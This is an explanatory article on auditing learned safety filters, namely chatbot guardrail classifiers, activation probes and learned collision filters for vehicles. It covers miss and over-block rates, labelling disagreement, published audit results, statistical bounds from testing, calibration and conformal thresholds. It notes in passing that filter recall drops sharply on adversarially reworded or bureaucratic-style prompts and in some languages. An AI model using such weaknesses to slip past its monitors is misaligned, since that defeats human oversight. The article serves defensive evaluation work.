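# Auditing and verifying safety filters built from learned components

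## What a learned safety filter does and what verifying it means

A safety filter inspects what enters a system, or what the system is about to do, and passes, blocks or changes it. For decades, control engineers have built such filters from equations and rules they wrote themselves. In a learned safety filter, the part that separates dangerous from harmless is trained on examples. AI companies use learned filters to screen conversations with chatbots, and robotics researchers use them to override the controls of cars, aircraft and walking machines. Nobody can read a trained model's rules from its code, so anyone who wants to rely on such a filter needs other grounds for trusting it: measurements of its errors, determined attempts to defeat it, mathematical proofs, and control over who runs it and who may change it.

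### From input to decision

A guardrail classifier is a learned safety filter that labels the text going into or out of a language model as safe or unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic developed to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a user asks a chemistry question, for example, the classifier first scores the question alone. As the language model writes its answer, the classifier scores the text in small batches, each time together with the conversation so far, because a sentence that looks innocent alone may be dangerous as the answer to a particular question.

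The arithmetic behind a score can be simple. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) turns a prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding), multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a raw score z. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a score between 0 and 1, so that a raw score of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a raw score of −2 about 0.12. The filter blocks the prompt if this score is at or above a threshold. Larger classifiers produce their scores in much the same way. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses a language model whose first output word is either "safe" or "unsafe". It takes the probability of "unsafe" as the score, so the operator can adjust the threshold, which wouldn't be possible if the model gave only a label.

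The choice of threshold can determine whether a filter allows or refuses a prompt. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. It sends a prompt to review if the uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely label, is at least 0.45, and it allows the rest. It therefore allows a prompt scored 0.40 unsafe and 0.58 safe. The filter also has a stricter setting, with an unsafe threshold of 0.35, which refuses the same prompt.

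To save computation, some operators replace a second language model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger network. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's Gemini model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers also tried using two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower one passes, a request that scores above the upper one counts as harmful, and anything in between goes to a full language model for a second check.

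The second running example is a simulated car from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026). The car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and its controller steers toward a goal but ignores obstacles. For each steering request, one neural network compresses an overhead picture of the scene into a short list of numbers, and another uses them to score the requested action. The score roughly estimates how much clearance the car will keep if it takes that action and then steers as safely as it can. Higher scores mean safer actions, the reverse of the chatbot example. After training, scores ranged from −7.5 to 27.5. The filter allows the request if it scores at least 0.1, and otherwise uses the highest-scoring action instead.

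A filter need not take over completely. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes a simple rule for a car with a human driver, which leaves the driver's action alone while the safety value is positive and overrides it otherwise. Because such overrides feel abrupt, Lidard and colleagues built a filter that makes the smallest correction it can, and tested it with 83 people in a racing simulator.

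Control engineers divide a safety filter into parts, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists as a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that replaces that action with the fallback's. More generally, a monitor is any component that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm, whether or not it can block actions. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same structure to conversations with AI systems. A chatbot has an easy fallback, since it can nearly always refuse. A moving car may have no fallback left by the time the danger is obvious, so its monitor has to predict whether the fallback will still work. According to *Human-AI Safety*, a mediocre fallback is tolerable as long as that prediction is accurate, though the filter then has to step in more often.

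### Written rules and trained ones

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a filter rule that a person can check with school physics. A car drives towards a wall. Its position is x₁, with the wall at zero and the car on the negative side, its speed towards the wall is x₂, and its brakes can slow it by one unit of speed per unit of time. While the car is approaching, the rule is to keep

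h = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

The reason is that stopping from speed x₂ takes a distance of x₂²/2, and the distance available is −x₁. At eight units from the wall and a speed of 4, h is 16 − 16 = 0, and this is the last moment to brake. At a speed of 5, h is −9, and the car can no longer stop before it hits the wall. A function like h, which is nonnegative inside a region that the controller can keep the machine from leaving, is called a barrier function. Every term in h has a physical meaning, so a reviewer could identify a wrong one.

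In a trained filter, a neural network replaces h. The code that runs the network is short and does little besides multiply and add. The filter's behaviour depends on the weights, which may number in the millions or billions and are learned from the training data. Retraining on other examples changes what the filter blocks without changing the code. Even *Reflex-Guard*, whose decision rule fits on one line, is hard to review by reading the code, because its weights apply to embedding coordinates that have no agreed meaning. A line-by-line reading can still usefully confirm that the program multiplies correctly, but the main concern is what the filter blocks.

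Engineers accept this because there is often no alternative. Exact methods for computing which states are safe take too much computation when there are many variables, as there are in a camera image, and there is no equation for which sentences are dangerous.

### Small checkers around large components

Runtime assurance lets a large unverified component control a system while a smaller one checks its actions and can overrule them. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn of nearly nine g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to predict the aircraft's path and have one reliable manoeuvre ready, but it did not need a model of the pilot.

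Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the checker gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work each time they update that controller. Testing the whole system instead is impractical for the strictest requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years.

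All this assumes a checker that people understand thoroughly. Such a checker is possible for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, since a conventional navigation system supplies the position and ordinary code compares it with the boundary. It isn't possible for most of the hazards a self-driving car faces, because the checker has to know where pedestrians are, and that takes a trained perception model. Even correct braking rules can fail if that model is wrong about what is on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, and so never worked out where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the car combined its sensor data in a particularly poor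 way and that better methods are now in use, though nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

Learned filters for robots have this problem. The filter in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) relies only on a colour camera. When the experimenters commanded a robot to drive straight ahead regardless of obstacles, the filter braked for a person crossing and steered around a fixed obstacle. These results are encouraging, but they are only demonstrations. Text filters are even further from the original idea, because recognising a dangerous answer requires understanding language. Anthropic's classifier for whole conversations is a language model retrained from Claude Haiku 3.5. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby advise treating AI components as untrusted black boxes with external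 checks, but concede that the checks may need AI as well.

The main loss with a learned filter is that people no longer thoroughly understand the checker, and the arrangement was supposed to rest on that understanding. The filter is also less independent, since a scene or a sentence that confuses the main system may confuse the filter for the same reason. A probe has a further weakness because its input comes from inside the model it guards, so an update to that model can change what that input means. People can still answer a narrower question by measuring how well the filter separates harmful from harmless, which is all it has to do.

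### Two ways to be wrong

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous items that a filter passes. Recall is one minus the miss rate. The over-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks. For a given model, moving the threshold to lower one error rate raises the other. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares a threshold that balances the two errors with a "pessimistic" one, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. The pessimistic threshold gives a miss rate of zero on those examples but does not guarantee that the filter will block new ones.

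Whether a missed danger or a false alarm matters more depends on the job. A lift door that fails to notice a person can injure someone, while a false alarm only makes people take the stairs. The designers of the F-16 system worried greatly about false alarms. One pilot told them that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

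Published figures often cover only one of a filter's two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These figures put an upper limit on how often the filter wrongly flags ordinary users, but they don't measure misses, since a filter that passed everything would flag 0%.

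In machines, over-blocks are hard to count because counting them requires knowing what would have happened without the filter. That can't be observed on a real road, but a simulator can run the same case with and without the filter. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports 100 test cases with five vehicles at a road intersection. Without the filter, 15 cases ended in a collision. With it, none did, though the filter also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely anyway.

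A better model can reduce both errors at once. The learned filters in *ConDR* (2026) achieved lower collision rates than rival methods without intervening more often.

A filter may also have more than one threshold. *PGuard* (2026) sets one for each category of harm, separately for questions and answers, and in one configuration the 29 thresholds for text answers range from 10% to 99%. A filter can therefore have a low overall error rate and still hardly work in one category.

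### Testing, verification, certification and audit

Testing means running the filter on chosen inputs and counting the errors. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), a small race car crashed in every run under its ordinary controller and in none with a learned filter, over 30 trajectories of up to 25 seconds. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but it doesn't show what the car would do from an untested starting point.

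Verification checks the filter against a specification, which states what the filter must do. In the strict sense, it covers every input in some stated set, including those that no tester thought of. Validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. Certification establishes that a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for its class of system. In the mathematical literature, however, a certificate is a proof or a statistical bound, with stated assumptions, that a filter has a property. In an audit, people who did not build the filter examine it, the evidence for it and how its operator runs it. They may draw on both tests and proofs.

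A verifier is the procedure that checks whether a property holds. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it confirms every true property. For example, if the property is "every input in this set scores at least 0.1", a sound verifier never confirms it when some input scores below 0.1, and a complete verifier always confirms it when every input scores at least 0.1.

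- Sound: a program that computes a deliberately low estimate of the smallest possible score, and approves only if the estimate reaches 0.1. If the true minimum is 0.2 and the estimate 0.05, it withholds approval from a true property, but it will never approve a false one.
- Complete: a program that tries 10,000 random inputs and approves if all of them pass. It approves every true property, along with any false one whose counterexamples the sample happened to miss.

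Viewed this way, testing is complete but not sound, and soundness matters more for safety. Checking every possible case is both sound and complete, but it is feasible only when there are few enough cases.

### Four places where an error can lie

When a filter lets harm through, the fault may lie in the specification, the trained model, the program that runs the model, or the conditions of use. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other three are right.

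The simulated car has a flaw of the first kind. Huriot and colleagues count a collision only when the car's centre point is inside an obstacle, so a car that clips an obstacle with its corner still meets the specification. Similarly, a perfect filter for weapons questions would pass a request for help with fraud. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about a system's surroundings to often be the most fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

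Even if the specification is correct, the model may have learned it imperfectly. Without a filter, the car spent on average 15.0 of about 603 steps below the required safety margin. With the filter, in the same conditions as in training, it still spent 1.2 steps below the margin. Even these numbers call for some caution because they are based on the learned safety score, not actual collisions, so an error in the score distorts both the filter and the count.

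The program that runs the filter can also differ from the one that was tested. *BanglaVeilGuard* uses a threshold of 0.43 in its main experiments but keeps 0.35 for deployment, so a service that loads the second setting runs a filter with different error rates from the published ones. An outdated weights file or a differently cropped camera image would also change the error rates, and people would be less likely to notice. Even the right program can fail if its inputs are faulty. Engineers gave the F-16 system separate checks for failed components because, with a broken navigation unit, a correct recovery manoeuvre could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

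Finally, the filter may meet conditions it wasn't prepared for. Engineers call the conditions a system is stated to handle its operational design domain. A distribution shift is a change in the inputs from those used in training or testing. When Huriot and colleagues disturbed the car's steering at random, the number of steps the filtered car spent below the margin rose from 1.2 to 4.8. Proofs are also vulnerable, because a guarantee derived from a model of a machine no longer holds once the real machine differs enough from the model. In text, a change in length can be enough to cause problems. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they redesigned the probe to pick out the highest-scoring passages instead of averaging over the whole text.

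## Measuring how often a filter errs

Counting a filter's errors requires knowing which items are really dangerous. In a driving simulator, a collision usually shows this, but text has no equivalent. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming*, this gap also makes it hard to prove anything about guardrail classifiers. Testers therefore compare the filter's verdicts with labels from human annotators or from a language model applying a written policy. They count each disagreement as an error, although the label itself may be wrong.

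### How far labellers agree

Some items have no obvious label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of an exchange that opens with a question about how much it usually costs to bribe the referee at a girls' school soccer match. The language models that labelled it split almost exactly in half over whether it was safe, while BeaverTails, the public dataset it comes from, labels it safe. If a filter blocks this exchange, the BeaverTails label makes that a false alarm, though about half of the models would have blocked it too.

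The percentage of items on which two labellers agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by luck if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences from a language model's training data. The students agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Two people who each kept five sentences in six at random would agree on 72% of them. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.46.

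Judge models can come closer to human labels than that. Sandoval and Topcu compared GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, with the human labels in two public datasets. It matched 92% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, with a kappa of 0.84, and 93% in WildGuardMix, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower for WildGuardMix because chance agreement is higher there, at about 70% compared with 50%. This agreement is good for most purposes, but a judge that differs from people on 7% or 8% of items can't be used to show that a filter's error rate, by human standards, is below 1%.

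Judges also disagree with one another. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the three pairs of automated safety judges had kappas of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. Overall trends were similar across judges, so a comparison between systems may still hold under a different judge even if the absolute rates change. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends keeping people involved, especially for subtle harms.

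### Wrong labels and different policies

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items labelled harmful, but 50 of them are actually harmless. A perfect filter passes those 50, so its measured miss rate is 5%. A worse filter that has learned the same mistakes from similar training data could have a measured miss rate of 0%.

Mistakes on this scale are realistic. When human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they kept 72.5% of the original labels. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, than among ordinary ones (18.7% against 7.0%).

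Developers have an interest in correcting labels that make their filters look bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a family of guardrail classifiers, reviews its own filters' failures and concludes that most of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. That may well be right, and the smaller filter's measured miss rate of 9.5% would then be too high. But reviewing only the failures can only lower the error rate, because it never examines items where the filter agrees with a wrong label. In a fairer check, reviewers would relabel a random sample of all items without knowing what the filter decided.

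In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 32,460 samples and accepted a label only if all three gave the same verdict and the same categories of harm. The models agreed on 20,133 samples (62%), and people decided the rest. This method saves a great deal of labour but misses any mistake that all three models make.

Even with perfect labelling, two filters can disagree because their policies differ, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either is malfunctioning. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrail classifiers of similar size on 308,308 web sentences. MD-Judge, an academic model, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that older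 toxicity filters had let through, 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

The same prompt can therefore have two correct labels. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual filter, used GPT-4o to label the same test prompts under both Llama Guard's policy and that of Aegis, a safety dataset, and kept both sets of labels. The correct label also depends on which part of an exchange it describes. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot refuses, the question is harmful but the answer is not. WildGuard's benchmark labels the two separately, and *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes some of the benchmark's disputed labels to testers who combine the two into one label.

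Mo and colleagues' results suggest how much a filter's measured accuracy can depend on the policy used to label the test. Llama Guard 3 classified 70.0% of their test samples correctly as released, and 88.2% after training on their labels. Many of the original errors probably came from applying different rules rather than from an inability to interpret the texts, though the training would also have taught the model quirks of the dataset. An operator should therefore write down its own policy before testing and label the test items by it.

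### What recent audits found

Filters with similar overall accuracy can fail in opposite ways. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on seven public benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The table shows the results for five small open models and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, whose calibration error Hu could not measure in the same way.

| Model | Over-block rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
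|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | not available |

Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, so its low miss rate is weak evidence of accuracy. The four dedicated guardrail classifiers in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harm outside the categories they were designed to cover. The open models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Reporting misses and false alarms on the same items is a practice worth copying in other audits.

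Commercial services show a similar spread. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. On a collection of long comments with openly hateful language, Amazon's service blocked 7.5% of harmless texts and missed 8.1% of hateful ones. On ToxiGen, whose partly machine-written texts express hatred without slurs, its miss rate rose to 51.9%. Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 20.9% of hateful texts in the first collection and 75.4% in ToxiGen. Its threshold may partly explain the misses. On ToxiGen, it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts but also caused more false alarms.

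Averages can also hide high error rates for particular groups. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's moderation service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues compared pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the word for a group. Any difference in score comes from that word, so the test depends much less on labels. They found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate.

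Stranisci and colleagues calculated their flag rates only on sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, so these are not over-block rates. Llama Guard flagged 30.1% of the sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. It also flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but a list of sexual words had flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, and much of that sample may simply have been sexual material. The two students would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they saw. That figure can't be taken as a false alarm rate, because the sample was chosen to favour cases where systems disagreed, and the students were judging training data by their own standards.

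Evidence on how language affects error rates is mixed. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took safety rules from official documents in 13 language settings and generated test questions directly in each language. On the simplest questions, recall among 11 existing guardrails ranged from 0.01 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 for its open model gpt-oss-safeguard. When the questions imitated professional or bureaucratic enquiries, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 0.34 to 0.03. Language accounts for only part of these results, because many of the rules concern content the filters were never meant to detect, and gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each question while most of the others did not. The researchers were also promoting their own guardrail, trained on data produced in the same way. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time.

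In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guardrails on African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. But Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that 22 of 61 model configurations gave unsafe answers more often in English than in languages with little training data. They studied chatbots' own refusals, so the result doesn't apply directly to separate filters. It is still a reason to measure a filter's errors in each language its operator serves, rather than assume it always performs best in English.

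### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a filter catches every dangerous example in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent examples in a row is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest m for which this chance is still at least 5%. Setting (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A perfect score on 100 examples is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.95%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 examples without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,740 examples to make the same claim.

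The "95%" describes the method. If the true miss rate were above the bound, the filter would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the rate before the test.

These numbers apply to each claim separately. *PGuard* uses 29 thresholds for different harms in text answers, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% in every category would require 29 × 2,995, or 86,855, dangerous examples. Hu's benchmarks have about 100 harmful items each, which is enough to tell an 8% miss rate from a 54% one. But if a model misses 10 of 100, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

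The bound also assumes independent examples, and near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose a tester writes 300 dangerous requests and has a language model reword each of them ten times. If the filter treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 examples are worth only 300, and a perfect score supports a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

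n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 examples are worth about 545, and the bound is 0.55%. Benchmarks often contain families like this. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, developed their harder questions from the simple ones and then added adversarial text to the harder versions, so a question that appears at all three levels shouldn't count as three independent examples.

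Reusing a test set to choose between filters can also make the chosen filter look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 examples and releases one that scores perfectly. If every version has a true miss rate of 3%, each has about a 4.8% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version scores perfectly is 62%. The released version's score then reflects the number of attempts more than the quality of the filter. A pessimistic threshold, set to catch every known example, has the same defect. Conformal calibration also chooses a threshold from examples, which are held out, but its guarantee accounts for that choice.

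Test examples from the same sources as the training data can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard on part of their collection, then tested them on two datasets they had left out. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. On unsafe items, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 91% on familiar sources to 37% on the new ones, and Llama Guard's fell from 90% to 66%. A different share of harmful items may explain some of the decline, but the drops are large. The best protection is a private test set that comes from sources the developers have not used, keeps related examples together, and is run as few times as possible.

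### Rare misses in live traffic

A deployed filter sees a very different mix of harmful and harmless items from a benchmark. Suppose it sees 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and has a recall of 95% and an over-block rate of 0.5%. It blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the exchanges it blocks are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, that figure would be more than 99%. Accuracy is even less informative here, because a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.99% of the time.

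The five misses are among some 995,000 passed exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.05 misses on average, so about 19 in 20 such samples would contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, reviewers would have to read roughly 450,000 exchanges. If they found none in 10,000, up to 0.03% of the passed exchanges could still be harmful by the 3/n rule, which would be about 300 misses. With only 95 harmful exchanges caught, recall could be as low as 24%.

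Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call one harmless exchange in 1,000 harmful, they will report ten false misses in a review of 10,000 harmless exchanges, which should find almost no misses. Any apparent miss needs a second opinion before it is counted.

Stratified review divides the passed exchanges into groups and samples some groups more heavily. The filter's own score is a natural way to divide them, since a harmful exchange that passed may have scored just below the threshold. Suppose four of the five misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring passed exchanges. Reviewing a random 8,000 of those would find 3.2 misses on average. Because each exchange in that group had an 80% chance of review, each miss found there counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the estimate for the group is correct on average, at four misses.

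The remaining 2,000 reviews are spread across about 985,000 exchanges with lower scores, so reviewers will almost certainly overlook the fifth miss. Finding no misses in those 2,000 would still be consistent with up to nearly 1,500 misses among the lower-scoring exchanges, far more than the 300 that an entirely random review would leave possible. Concentrating on high scores makes misses easier to find but weakens the evidence about lower-scoring exchanges.

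Score-weighted review selects each exchange with probability proportional to its score, instead of using fixed groups. An exchange scored 0.4 is then 400 times as likely to be selected as one scored 0.001. If reviewers find a miss scored 0.001, it has to count 400 times as much in the estimate as a miss scored 0.4, so a single such miss can change the result greatly. Reserving some reviews for a purely random sample limits these weights, but low-scoring misses remain hard to find.

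How serious this is depends on how well the scores reflect mistakes. Hu found that sending the least confident half of the decisions to people lowered the error rate among the rest for every model, but the size of the drop varied widely. Sandoval and Topcu looked beyond the score and trained probes to predict when a classifier's verdict was wrong. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, correcting the verdicts the probes flagged caught 29% to 81% of the harm the classifier had missed, with harm labeled by GPT-5-Nano. Reviewers could use such a probe to choose what to read, but it would still leave many misses unfound.

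Operators can also look for misses without relying on the filter, using sources such as user reports or a second classifier trained on different data. They can plant known dangerous requests in the filter's traffic and count how many it catches. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of danger the testers thought to plant.

### Whether a score is a probability

If scores were reliable probabilities of harm, an operator could estimate how many harmful items the filter missed, without labels, by adding up the scores of everything it passed. Such scores are called calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of items scored 0.8 are harmful.

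The usual measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts verdicts into bins by the model's confidence in them, then finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. A bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and 75% correct verdicts has a gap of 0.20. Hu found that all six of the main general-purpose models he tested were overconfident on average.

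A well-calibrated filter can still miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but missed more than half of the harmful items. Average calibration error can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, which it repeatedly flagged with high confidence.

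Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides the raw score by a number T, learned from labelled examples, before applying the sigmoid function. With T = 4, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.98. In Hu's tests this reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, because the threshold was 0.5 and a raw score of zero still gives 0.5. An operator using any other threshold has to convert it to keep the same verdicts. At T = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

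A filter calibrated on a balanced test set will be miscalibrated on live traffic, where harm is rare. On balanced data, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that the item is harmful. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, those odds become 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. An operator can correct for this, but only with a good estimate of how common harm is, which is often what the operator was trying to measure.

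Even excellent calibration may be too coarse for counting rare misses. Sandoval and Topcu's probes had calibration errors of 0.011 to 0.014 on data similar to their training data. Over 995,000 passed exchanges, a consistent overestimate of 0.011 would add almost 11,000 false misses to the five real ones in the example. Such estimates are more useful for detecting changes in traffic, and Sandoval and Topcu also use them this way.

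### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing life-critical software. One, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers requirements as strict as those for aircraft controls. If a continuously running system goes t hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/t per hour. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per billion hours, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example, therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the test would take 34 years, and strictly speaking it would have to start again after any change to the software.

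Combining several filters can reduce the testing needed to show a low miss rate, but only if their misses are assumed to be independent. That is a poor assumption for classifiers trained on the same public datasets or built from the same language model. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous items and their misses are independent, only 0.01% get past both. Showing directly that fewer than 0.01% pass both would take 29,956 independent examples of dangerous items with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli examined the equivalent proposal for software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program, and concluded that no feasible experiment could establish the independence it needs.

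In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered what a reasonable person should believe after a run of successes. Suppose that before testing, every miss rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n dangerous examples without a miss, the chance that the filter also catches the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, and the chance of catching every example in a longer run is lower. Someone who begins with good reasons to trust the system can conclude more, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that a person would have to be nearly convinced of an extremely low failure rate before the tests to be confident of it afterward.

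Tests of text filters are limited more by the supply of dangerous examples than by testing time. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million independent examples without a miss. The largest test set in Hartmann and colleagues' audit had about 25,000 hateful texts, so even a perfect score would only have supported an upper bound of 0.012% on the miss rate. Realistic examples of weapons questions are scarcer, and experts have to judge them. A language model could generate millions, but many would be variations on the same few ideas, so their full number could no longer be used as n in the 3/n rule.

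## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

An operator with a limited supply of dangerous examples can use them to choose the threshold, instead of only testing one chosen earlier. Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that limits the miss rate however poor the classifier is, provided that future dangerous items come from the same source as the examples.

### From scores to a threshold

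*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies the procedure to a robot's safety filter. The same procedure works for text. Higher scores mean more danger.

1. Finish training the classifier and make no further changes to it.
2. Score n dangerous examples that played no part in the training.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
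4. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate δ and compute k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.
5. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and block every item that scores at or above it.

With n = 999 and δ = 1%, k is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold.

To see why this works, suppose we add a new dangerous item to the 999 examples. The 1,000 items are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order, as they are when drawn independently from one source. The new item's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The item passes the filter only if it scores below the tenth-lowest example, which puts it among the ten lowest of the 1,000. The chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the chance is at most k/(n + 1), which never exceeds δ.

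Now suppose the operator has 99 calibration examples and wants a miss rate of at most 0.1%. Then k = ⌊0.001 × 100⌋ = 0, so none of the scores can serve as the threshold. The lowest score would only guarantee a miss rate of at most 1/100, or 1%, so the filter must block everything to guarantee 0.1%. The operator needs at least 999 calibration examples to avoid this.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. But a filter with random scores would have to block about 99% of harmless items to block 99% of dangerous ones.

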